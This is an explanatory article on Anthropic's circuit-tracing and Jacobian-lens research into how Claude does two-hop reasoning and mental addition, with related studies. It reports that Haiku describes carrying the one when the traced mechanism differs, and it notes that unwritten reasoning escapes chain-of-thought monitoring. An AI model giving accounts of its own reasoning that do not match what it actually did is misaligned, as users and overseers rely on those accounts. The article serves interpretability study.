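# Multi-step reasoning and mental arithmetic inside Claude: the findings of Joshua Batson's team at Anthropic

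## Who did the work and how they trace a computation inside Claude

Claude is a family of large language models from the American company Anthropic. A language model continues a text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. Training on a huge body of text sets the model's internal numbers, and nobody programs the rules it uses to predict. Anthropic's researchers can look up every number, but this explains very little. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what the numbers compute.

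Anthropic published two long papers on 27 March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described a method for following a computation through a model step by step. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Three of its cases concern what Haiku does without writing anything down first. Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas by way of an internal step for Texas. It adds 36 and 59 along several parallel paths. When asked how it did the sum, it describes carrying the one, which is not the method the researchers found.

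Both papers list the same 27 authors. Emmanuel Ameisen is listed first on *Circuit Tracing*, Jack Lindsey led the *Biology* paper, and Joshua Batson was a core contributor and the corresponding author on both. Calling this the work of Batson's team is fair but slightly imprecise. The host of his Stanford lecture, also titled *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, introduced him as leading the circuits effort within Anthropic's interpretability team, while Anthropic's job page lists Chris Olah as the research lead. Batson trained in pure mathematics and previously worked on genomics and microscopy at the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a biomedical research institute.

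Batson explained why the team chose the word "biology" in a podcast episode with the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, published as *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works* (Frazier, Batson and Patja, 2025). An engineer can step through ordinary software line by line because a person wrote each line. A trained network is closer to something grown, so Batson's group studies it roughly as one studies an organism, by finding parts and interfering with them. Batson uses aspirin to illustrate why it is useful to understand something that already works. Willow bark relieved headaches before anyone knew why, but knowing the compound let chemists make it without the trees, and make other drugs as well. Batson also distinguishes explainability from interpretability, since an explanation has to make sense to the listener and may do so without being causally correct, while an interpretation has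 to get the mechanism right.

Batson told Frazier that the field was "still in elementary school". Fifteen months later, researchers still lacked a strong theory of why training produces the structures they keep finding, according to the abstract of Batson's talk *Interpretability* (2026).

### Inside a forward pass

Claude is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It cuts text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a list of numbers. This list, called the residual stream, passes through a stack of layers, and each layer processes it and adds to it. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between token positions, so the position of the last word in a sentence can hold information about a name six words earlier. The MLP processes each position separately using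 artificial neurons, which add up weighted inputs and pass on a signal when the total is large enough.

After the last layer, the model converts the list of numbers at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and picks the next token from those with high scores. A forward pass is one run from the input text to that prediction, during which the model writes nothing down. The model then adds the new token to the text and runs again.

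Researchers have mostly had little success studying language models by picking a neuron and seeing what activates it. Batson showed the Stanford audience a neuron that responded to computer code, Chinese text, mathematics and hemlock in connection with Socrates. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire disputed this account in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), arguing as a working hypothesis that most neurons are readable directly, without a second network to untangle them. Cammarata estimated that in the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles, meaning the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity, have one main function.

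In 2025 Anthropic's team took superposition for granted and looked for combinations of neurons instead. They had already used this approach on an earlier model, Claude 3 Sonnet, to extract about 30 million features, which are learned units that are each active on few inputs and often stand for a concept a person can name. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, to photographs of it, and to a sentence about driving from San Francisco to Marin that never mentioned it. It bothered Batson that the feature didn't show how the model had recognized the bridge or what it did next with that information.

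### Building an attribution graph

To get at the steps, the researchers train a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers. They call it a cross-layer transcoder. It has features where the MLPs have neurons, and each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Write x(ℓ) for the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) for the activity of the features that read from it, and ŷ(ℓ) for the imitation of that layer's MLP output. Then:

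a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( E(ℓ) · x(ℓ) )

ŷ(ℓ) = the sum, over all layers ℓ′ ≤ ℓ, of D(ℓ′→ℓ) · a(ℓ′)

E and D are tables of learned weights for reading and writing, and JumpReLU is a function that outputs zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. Training minimizes the squared difference between ŷ and the real MLP output, plus a penalty on active features. Without the penalty, the transcoder could use all its features all the time and would be no easier to interpret than the neurons. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

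The replacement model is the original model with the transcoder in place of its MLP layers. When it runs on its own, it drifts away from the original because errors at one layer feed into the next. Ameisen and colleagues measured this drift in a small 18-layer research model. They excluded easy cases by testing only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, and the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of them. That figure does not apply to Haiku, for which they report a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%, against roughly 11.5% for the small model. The transcoder therefore misses a fair amount of what Haiku's MLPs do.

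For each prompt, the researchers therefore patch the replacement. They run the real model, record the gap between the real MLP output and its imitation at every layer, and add that gap back as an error term. They also freeze the attention patterns (which positions drew on which others, and how strongly) and the model's internal rescaling factors at their values from the real run. The patched version reproduces the original's output exactly, but the error terms would force a match however poor the features were. *Circuit Tracing* compares the patched version to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

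The freezing has a practical payoff: the direct effect of one active feature on another becomes a multiplication.

A = a · w

Here a is the activity of the source feature and w is the combined weight of all the direct routes from source to target. In an invented example, a source with activity 4 and weight 0.5 adds 2 to the target's input, and one with activity 3 and weight −1 subtracts 3. The contributions from all sources add up to the target's total input. An attribution graph records these contributions for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the candidate outputs, and each arrow has a value of A.

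Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning program estimates how much each node influences the answer, directly or indirectly, and discards those with little influence. At the default setting, it removes about nine in ten nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behavior. Hundreds of nodes often remain. A researcher then reads examples of text that activate each feature, labels it, and merges features with related roles into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the merging but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed, so the diagrams in both papers depend on a good deal of human judgment.

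All of this describes the replacement model and is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. The researchers test it with interventions in the real model, suppressing or amplifying a supernode to see whether the rest of the graph and the final answer change as predicted. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital" and for "Analytics" both feed a group of features that promotes "DA". When the researchers reversed the sign of either word's features, that group weakened, as the graph predicted.

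### How far to trust the graphs

Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successes, which they call existence proofs, and admit that the sample is biased. So a clear graph for the Dallas question is evidence that Haiku can work that way on that prompt, but it doesn't show how often Haiku does so in general.

The largest gap in the graphs is that they don't explain attention. Because the researchers freeze the attention patterns, the graphs show what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. For some prompts, that is the main thing to explain. For example, when a multiple-choice question asks what year World War II ended, Haiku answers "B", for 1945. The graph traces this answer back to features at the position of option B but doesn't show how the model picked out 1945 as correct.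 Ameisen and colleagues say they chose case studies in which attention was not central, and that the graphs were essentially useless for many other prompts.

Error terms can also hide part of a computation. They feed into other nodes but have no inputs, so any path traced back to one stops there. When the letters in a request for malware were scrambled, nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error term, and the researchers could not trace where the model's refusal came from.

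Cross-layer features also make any claim about the order of steps less certain, because a feature that can write to many layers at once can compress a long chain into a single step. With a transcoder built separately for each layer, the graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" showed a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer version folded them all into features at layer 1. This makes the graph far easier to read, but it hides how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. If the real model also works this way, the short chain misdescribes it.

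Interventions remedy much of this, but only up to a point. Ameisen and colleagues found that one feature's influence on another in the graph predicted fairly well the effect of deleting the first in the real model, with a rank correlation of 0.72. When they disturbed the replacement and the original in the same way, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 where 1 is perfect agreement, but the discrepancies compounded over the following layers. The case-study tests also change whole supernodes at once, usually at whichever layer gives the biggest effect. These tests hold activity fixed up to the layer where they intervene, so some agreement with the graph before that point is automatic. For this reason Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's output. They also settled their labels and groupings before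 measuring any effects, so they could not redraw the groups afterwards to fit the results.

I would add, as they do, that the transcoder was never meant to last.

### The Jacobian lens

On 6 July 2026, Anthropic published *A global workspace in language models* and the technical paper behind it, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). The papers introduced a different tool, the Jacobian lens, which takes the state of the residual stream partway through a forward pass and lists the words that this state makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later. The lens does not use a transcoder, so transcoder errors do not affect it.

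The idea is to nudge an intermediate state slightly and measure how the final state moves. With h(ℓ, t) for the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, the researchers compute one matrix per layer:

J(ℓ) = the average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The average runs over positions t, over every position t′ from t onward, and over 1,000 prompts. On a single prompt the result would mix up a general readiness to say "Texas" with whatever that prompt happens to use the idea of Texas for; averaging is meant to keep the general readiness. To read a state, one multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the model's own last step, the matrix W that turns final states into token scores:

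lens(h) = softmax( W · norm( J(ℓ) · h ) )

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Without J, the formula is the logit lens, an older technique that treats a middle layer as if it used the same coordinates as the last one.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, "halfway" and "done" appeared in the lens's readout, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. According to the same paper, the lens only finds concepts that are single tokens, so it would normally miss a two-word name such as New Mexico, and its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The lens also doesn't trace how the concepts it finds got there, which is what an attribution graph is for.

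Anthropic published invited commentaries on the work, including from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues and from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda accepts the central claims and calls the lens useful but limited. Nanda and two junior researchers built their own version for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using only 25 prompts, and reproduced several of the experiments. Nanda still expects the lens to produce false positives and considers it better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. Nanda also points out that, on the benchmarks in Anthropic's appendix, versions of the lens that ignore future tokens do only slightly better than the logit lens.

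An amateur replication on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, had the opposite result. The logit lens did better than the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. The main score was how highly each lens ranked the token the model was about to produce, which favors the logit lens because it is built for that. But the Jacobian lens also did worse on a second score, which covered the next one to five tokens and should have favored it. This is real evidence against the Jacobian lens, at least in models of up to 355 million parameters. However, neither score tests whether a lens can find a concept that the model uses but never outputs, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2.

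The neuroscientist Erik Hoel attacked the whole project in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*. According to a summary in *Anthropic’s global workvibes theory*, Hoel objects that the logit lens already recovers much of the structure, and that Anthropic's released code, run on open models, does not divide the layers into clear input, workspace and output bands. If so, the comparison with a workspace in the brain is weaker. Reading an unstated "Texas" off a middle layer is a more modest use of the lens that does not depend on the bands.

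## How Claude gets from Dallas to Austin

Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Austin" with 98% probability. A person would probably work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, and Haiku might do the same within one forward pass. But it might instead have memorized the ending of a very similar sentence in its training data, and so go from Dallas to Austin without using Texas as a step. Both methods give the same answer, so the output alone can't show which one Haiku uses.

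### The graph for the Dallas question

Lindsey and colleagues built an attribution graph for this prompt and grouped its features into supernodes. The "capital" supernode includes four features that respond most to the English word itself, and others that respond to the same idea in Turkish, Hindi or Indonesian, or to a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong. The Texas supernode contains features for various Texas-related contexts, none of them specific to Dallas or Austin.

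The researchers labeled the "say a capital" and "say Austin" supernodes partly by the words their features push the model to output. For example, one "say Austin" feature responds to landmarks in central Texas, but it matters here because it promotes "Austin" more than any other token.

Simplified, the graph has three routes:

- Dallas → Texas → say Austin
- capital → say a capital → say Austin
- Dallas → say Austin

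The Dallas features, with some help from features for the word "state", activate the Texas features. In parallel, the "capital" features activate the "say a capital" features. The Texas features alone would allow Houston as an answer, and the "say a capital" features alone would allow Sacramento, but together they favor Austin. They raise its score both directly and through the "say Austin" features. A third route, which Lindsey and colleagues call a shortcut, bypasses the Texas features. The graph therefore supports both the hypothesis that Haiku works out the state and the hypothesis that it directly associates the two cities.

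### Suppressing and swapping the steps

To test the graph in Haiku itself, the researchers set one supernode at a time to −2 times its normal activity. This reverses the features' effect instead of only removing it.

When the researchers suppressed Dallas, the activity of the Texas features fell to zero, while "say a capital" kept 88% of its activity. Haiku's top answers became Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%), which are capitals of other states. Suppressing "say a capital" had the opposite effect, making "Texas" the top answer at 76%, with Houston among the alternatives. When the researchers suppressed Texas, no answer stood out and Austin dropped to 6%. Suppressing "state" had little effect, with Austin staying at 91%.

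Before the layer where the researchers intervene, some agreement with the graph is automatic, which may explain part of the fall in the Texas features after they suppressed Dallas. After that layer, the graph can be wrong because mechanisms missing from it can overwhelm the effect it predicts, or because an indirect effect it predicts may not exist in Haiku. The answer "Albany" is better evidence because the procedure doesn't guarantee it.

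Swapping features between prompts is a stronger test. When the sentence is about Oakland instead of Dallas, Haiku's graph has the same shape, with California in place of Texas and Sacramento in place of Austin. On the Dallas prompt, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and turned on the California features from the Oakland prompt. Haiku then answered Sacramento instead of Austin. They repeated this with four other places.

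| City in the source prompt | Features replacing Texas | Injection strength | Haiku's answer to the Dallas prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento (97%) |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta (78%) |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria (92%) |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing (66%) |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople (93%) |

The last three needed four times the strength of the first two. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for a province, a country or an empire fit less naturally into a mechanism that the prompt has set up for a US state. Even with an injection as crude as eight times normal strength, something later in the network still turned the place into its capital. With British Columbia injected, Victoria got 92% and "British" only 1%, though "British" might have scored higher if the injection had simply made Haiku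 talk about the injected place.

The Texas features in the original graph raise Austin's score directly as well as through other features, so the California features may also raise Sacramento's score directly. The 2025 experiments don't rule out that this direct effect is strong enough for the swap to change the answer without Haiku looking anything up.

### Could the transcoder have the chain wrong?

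A more general objection is that cross-layer transcoders can compress several steps into one. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, demonstrates this on a tiny network whose true steps are known. The researchers set the network's weights by hand so that it computed (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) in two stages. The first layer worked out whether a differed from b and whether c differed from d, and the second layer combined the results. They then trained a cross-layer transcoder on the network. It reproduced the outputs perfectly with no active features at the second layer, because features at the first layer wrote the final answer directly. The training penalty encourages this because it increases less when an active feature writes to one more layer than when another feature activates.

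The paper's evidence from real language models is preliminary. When Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, completed the text of a standard software license, a cross-layer transcoder made the process look like pure memorization. Transcoders built separately for each layer showed the model using general grammar features as well as memorized text. Nobody knows the true mechanism, so the separate transcoders could be the ones that are wrong.

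This bias casts little doubt on the Texas step in the Dallas graph, because it removes intermediate steps and Texas appears anyway. The shortcut, a direct arrow from Dallas to "say Austin", looks doubtful, because the graph would show the same arrow if the transcoder had collapsed a two-step chain. Lindsey and colleagues report no experiment that blocks this arrow while leaving the route through Texas intact.

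Transcoders can also mislead by reproducing a network's outputs through a different mechanism. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes this research, argues this with the example of a network that computes absolute values with two neurons. So I wouldn't rely on the graph alone to show that Claude goes through Texas, but the swaps are hard to explain if it doesn't. The claim that Haiku also takes a shortcut is plausible but has less evidence.

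### Earlier evidence, and a test on 100 capitals

Yang and colleagues had reported evidence of unwritten two-step reasoning in 2024, before Anthropic's study. That same year, Biran and colleagues examined in *Hopping Too Late* why models that know both facts often fail to combine them. They proposed that a model may identify the intermediate concept too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the fact needed for the second step. Lindsey and colleagues added a graph of the whole route in a commercial model and experiments that swapped the intermediate step.

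Their graph covers only one sentence, though, and annotating a graph by hand can take one to two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini group the features for a few cents per graph. They wrote 100 two-hop questions about capitals, half with a US state as the intermediate concept and half with a country, and found a supernode for the intermediate concept in 97. In two of the other three, the features were there but GPT-5 mini didn't group them.

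Patel and colleagues studied Gemma-2-2B, so the 97 isn't a direct measure of how often Claude takes this route. But they used single-layer transcoders, which can't skip steps by writing to many layers, and the intermediate concept still appeared. They also gave GPT-5 mini each prompt while it was grouping, which could have biased it toward finding a state or country, so they checked the groups with interventions in Gemma. Suppressing the intermediate concept made the correct answer less likely and doubling it made that answer more likely, including on questions Gemma had originally got wrong. Gemma can therefore have the right intermediate concept and still give the wrong answer.

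### Swapping the intermediate concept in newer Claude models

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the July 2026 study that introduced the Jacobian lens, revisited two-hop questions without using a transcoder. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

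The lens assigns each word a direction in the residual stream. To exchange two concepts, the researchers put their directions side by side in a matrix V, measure how much of each the current state h contains, and switch the two amounts:

c = V⁺ · h

h(new) = h + V · ( swap(c) − c )

Here V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which recovers the two amounts even when the directions overlap. If a state contained 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap would leave it with 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant" and change nothing else. The researchers made the swap at every token position.

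They tried this on 50 two-hop prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer matching the replacement became the top choice on 54% of prompts for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

They also tested whether the direction for "spider" in the 2025 swaps might have contained some "8". If it did, exchanging spider for ant would work at the same depth in the network as exchanging 8 for 6. In Sonnet 4.5, exchanging the intermediate concepts took effect earlier, by a median of about 17%. The model therefore seems to use the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer.

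A related experiment tested whether the same representation could serve several questions. In prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, the researchers swapped the representation of France for that of China, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the right new answer 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked most reliably for countries. This is what one would expect if "Texas" is a general-purpose input that the model can use for any question about the state, including its capital.

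The failures are harder to interpret. The exchange failed on 30% of the two-hop prompts in Sonnet 4.5. The model may have memorized the completion, or the lens may have had the wrong direction for the concept. In the 192 trials, failures were concentrated where the lens had found the original concept only weakly, which fits either explanation.

In an informal Anthropic update from October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) describe a version of the lens called the J++ lens. It sorts internal states into clusters, fits a separate matrix to each and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens surfaced intermediate concepts more reliably than the original, but they ask readers to treat the result as they would a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

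### How much of the intermediate concept matters

The Jacobian lens captures only a small part of what the model represents about a concept such as China. To test whether the model uses that part in its reasoning, researchers in the July 2026 study built a second representation of each intermediate concept without the lens. They averaged the model's internal states over prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average over all the intermediate concepts. They split the result into a part made from 25 lens directions, which typically held 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder.

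When the researchers swapped only the lens part on 90 two-hop prompts, the answer was redirected on 61%, about the same as the 60% from swapping the lens directions themselves. Swapping the much larger remainder worked on 28%, but it could have acted indirectly, by leading later layers to write the new concept back into the lens directions. When the researchers clamped those directions at their original values, swapping the remainder worked on 6%. So most of what the model represents about China seems to matter little for this kind of question.

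They also deleted the ten strongest lens directions at each token position, across a range of layers, sparing those for words the model was already likely to output next. Sonnet 4.5 normally got nearly all the two-hop questions right, but its accuracy fell to near zero when the deletion covered the widest range of layers. Its performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification barely dropped. If memorized shortcuts were enough to answer the two-hop questions, the model should have gotten more of them right after the deletion.

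Translation, summarization and open-ended trivia also got much worse, so the deletion removes something broader than the second hop. The results on grade-school math problems are easier to interpret. The deletion hurt Sonnet much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered them directly, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text.

### When the second step fails

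Questions like the Dallas one are probably among the easier two-hop questions, since Texas and its capital often appear together in text. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested three open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, on chains of facts from Wikidata, with written reasoning turned off. Although the models had learned every fact involved, they combined two facts from memory correctly only 37–64% of the time, and their accuracy was at most 12% on chains of four or more steps. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, all three models got at least 94% right on chains of up to three steps.

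*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely reason for the trouble with remembered facts. The team trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented entities and relations. The training data included every individual fact but only some of the two-step combinations. The model could handle a new combination if its second fact had already been used as a second step in training, but it failed if that fact had appeared only by itself, even though it could state the fact when asked directly.

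The first step was working in both cases. Zhang and colleagues found the intermediate entity at layer 5, and could replace its representation with one from a different context without spoiling the answer. The failure came in the layers above. When the network learns a fact such as "the capital of Texas is Austin", its lower layers can finish the lookup, so the upper layers only have to turn the result into an output. In a two-step question, the upper layers receive "Texas" and have to do the lookup, which they were never trained to do for that fact.

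This makes Biran and colleagues' account more specific, and it suggested a fix. Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four and ran the network twice, so that it could also do with an intermediate result whatever it had learned to do with a word. The network then generalized to every kind of combination they tested.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) reaches a similar diagnosis for facts added by fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. Fine-tuning stores the fact in a form suited to giving it as an answer, but the second reasoning step requires a form that can be read as an entity.

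Multi-step reasoning also depends on a model's size and training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. Each model was given three people's birth years and three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, then asked for a birth year that required combining two of these facts. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. The models in *ImplicitHop* did well on chains of two or three when the facts were in the prompt, as they were here, so the ability seems to appear late in the development of language models.

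Models' ability to reason without writing out their steps has kept growing since. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff found that the length of task models can complete without a chain of thought has doubled roughly every year. That is slower than the doubling every few months that the evaluator METR found for tasks in general. The growth still matters for safety, because people who monitor a model by reading its chain of thought can't see reasoning the model never writes down.

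## How Claude adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the size of the sum, working out its last digit separately, and then combining the two. As with the Dallas question, the right answer alone doesn't show which method Haiku used. It could also have memorized the sum or used the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1.

The researchers used the prompt "calc: 36+59=". The 18-layer research model did much better with the prefix "calc:". Haiku didn't need it, but they kept it so that they could compare the two models. Both had the same structure, but the patterns were clearer in Haiku.

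### From two numbers to 95

To see what each feature does during addition, the researchers ran all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99. They recorded each feature's activity at the equals sign and plotted it on a grid, with a along one side and b along the other. A feature that depends on only one of the numbers makes horizontal or vertical stripes. A feature for a particular sum makes a diagonal line, because pairs with the same sum, such as 30+65, 31+64 and 32+63, lie on the same diagonal. A feature that is active only when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9 makes a lattice of evenly spaced dots. The plot completely describes the feature's behavior on these 10,000 sums, so labeling these features takes less judgment than labeling the "Texas" and "say a capital" features did.

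With "_" for any digit and "~" for "about", the graph for 36+59 looks roughly like this:

- _6 and _9 → "_6 + _9" → sum ends in 5
- ~36 and ~60 → "~36 + ~60" → sum is ~92
- sum ends in 5, and sum is ~92 → 95

The features in the middle of the first two lines are lookup-table features, which respond to a combination of two inputs. Popular accounts usually describe only these two of the three paths in Ameisen and colleagues' diagram. Some features respond to a number's last digit, some to the number itself and some only to its rough size. They feed a last-digit path, a moderate-precision path and a low-precision path. The last two paths help estimate the size of the sum.

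The estimate can be rough because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. Suppose the size paths narrow the sum to between 88 and 97. The last-digit path favors numbers ending in 5, and 95 is the only one in that range. If the estimate covered more than ten numbers, two of them could end in 5.

This also explains how Haiku gets the right answer without carrying. Forgetting to carry the 1 would give 85, which is ten too low, and even a rough estimate of 36+59 rules that out. Nothing in the graph corresponds to a carried 1, although Haiku mentions carrying one when asked how it got the answer.

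### Why lookup-table features are needed

It might seem simpler for a "sum is 5" feature to take its input directly from the two numbers. Ameisen and colleagues show that this is impossible for a unit that adds up its inputs and becomes active above a threshold. Let u(a) be the contribution of the first number, v(b) that of the second, and t the threshold. The feature is active when u(a) + v(b) − t is positive. It has to be active for 1+4 and for 2+3, so both of these must be positive:

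u(1) + v(4) − t

u(2) + v(3) − t

Their total is therefore positive as well. But the same terms can be regrouped:

[ u(1) + v(3) − t ] + [ u(2) + v(4) − t ]

If this total is positive, at least one of the brackets must be positive. So the feature is also active for 1 + 3 = 4 or for 2 + 4 = 6, whatever u and v are.

A lookup-table feature avoids the problem because it covers only one combination. In an invented example, a first number ending in 6 adds 1 to the feature's input, a second number ending in 9 adds another 1, and the threshold is 1.5, so the feature is active only when both conditions hold. A "sum ends in 5" feature can then take its input from the lookup-table features for 0+5, 1+4, 2+3, 6+9 and 7+8. Lindsey and colleagues compare this to the addition table for one-digit numbers, which many people also know by heart.

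The argument depends on the units adding their inputs, as Ameisen and colleagues assume for both Haiku's neurons and the transcoder's features. Some other models have gated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums. For whole numbers, the product (a + b − 4.5) · (5.5 − a − b) is positive only when a + b is 5, so a gated neuron can detect a particular sum in one step. Addition may therefore not always require lookup-table features, which may be a consequence of using units that add their inputs.

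### Suppressing one path at a time

The researchers tested the graph by reversing the sign of one supernode at a time in Haiku. When they did this to the last-digit features of either number, the whole last-digit path weakened, including "_6 + _9", "sum ends in 5" and a later feature for sums ending in 95. The size features, including "sum is ~92", stayed mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features weakened the size estimate but not the last-digit path. The two kinds of path therefore seem largely independent.

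The answers themselves are harder to explain. With _6 suppressed, Haiku confidently answered 98. The 8 is the last digit of 9+9, as if both numbers ended in 9. By the same logic, suppressing _9 should give the last digit of 6+6 and an answer of 92, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise taking "such numerology" with a grain of salt. Both wrong answers are in the nineties, as expected from the separate size paths. But the graph doesn't show why the last digit became 1, so the match between 98 and 9+9 may be a coincidence.

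When the researchers reversed the "_6 + _9" feature, Haiku's answers spread over a range of about 5. This suggests that the size paths are precise enough, since they only need to narrow the sum to ten numbers. Reversing the feature for sums ending in 95 spread the answers over a wider range.

To go beyond one sum, Ameisen and colleagues looked at the connection weights between all features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts. These weights don't change from prompt to prompt, and they show the same general arrangement, with features for single numbers feeding lookup-table features, which feed sum features. Many features also influence the output directly. For example, "_6 + _9" raises the scores of numbers ending in 5, and a rough-size feature raises those of numbers in its range. Almost no feature represents the full answer until the very last layers. The weights belong to the transcoder,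 though, so they are weaker evidence about Haiku than the interventions.

### A bag of heuristics or a clock?

Other researchers had studied addition in open models and reached different conclusions. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined individual neurons in four models, including Llama3-8B and GPT-J, and found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for most of the arithmetic. One neuron was active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to even numbers, particular remainders or repeated digits. The team sorted 91% of the most important neurons into such types and called the collection a "bag of heuristics", meaning many simple rules that each favor some answers and together pick out the right one.

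Nikankin and colleagues tested this by switching off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on problems that the rule applied to, and by less on other problems. They also found that when Llama3-8B got a sum wrong, the neurons that applied supported the correct answer somewhat less strongly than when the model got a sum right. They had suspected that too few rules applied to the sums it got wrong, but slightly more neurons applied to those than to the ones it got right.

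Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how three models represent numbers. They found that a good description of the internal state for a number a is a helix:

helix(a) = C · [ a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), … ], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

C is a matrix fitted to the model. The first term is the number's size, and each cosine and sine pair gives the position of a hand on a dial with T marks. The model adds two numbers by turning the hands, so this method is called the Clock algorithm. On the dial with ten marks, 36 puts the hand at 6, and turning it 59 more marks brings it to 5. On the dial with 100 marks, it ends at 95. That dial would be enough if the model could read it exactly, but neighboring numbers are less than 4 degrees apart on it. They are 36 degrees apart on the dial with ten marks and on opposite sides of the dial with two.

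In GPT-J, inserting the fitted helix restored the right answer nearly as well as inserting the real internal state. Removing the helix did about as much damage as removing the whole state. But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices. They suspected that it uses the identity cos(a+b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b), and they acknowledged that the clock could be one of several methods running together.

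Both studies included GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference in models alone doesn't explain their disagreement. They differ partly in how they describe the same behavior. A neuron that is active whenever a sum ends in 5 counts as a heuristic in one study, while the other treats its activity as a wave that repeats every ten numbers. The more important disagreement is over whether such neurons form an organized procedure.

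Ameisen and colleagues side mostly with the first account. They find matching features in Haiku and conclude that it uses several heuristics, not one coherent program. But the heuristics build on each other in a definite order, from single numbers to lookup tables to sums, so they are more structured than the word "bag" suggests. Ameisen and colleagues also regard their features as high- and low-precision versions of the clock. Their account differs from the clock account by including features for numbers that start with particular digits, such as 95_, which waves don't describe. They concede that the transcoder may not divide up the computation in the simplest way, and that some of its less important features may be by-products of a wave-like representation.

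The closest thing to a decisive experiment came a year later. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Switching them off cut accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other neurons instead left it at 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups whose activity repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, and each group's combined output indicates where the sum falls in that cycle. When the researchers switched off only the two neurons for odd and even, the model's predictions shifted toward neighboring numbers.

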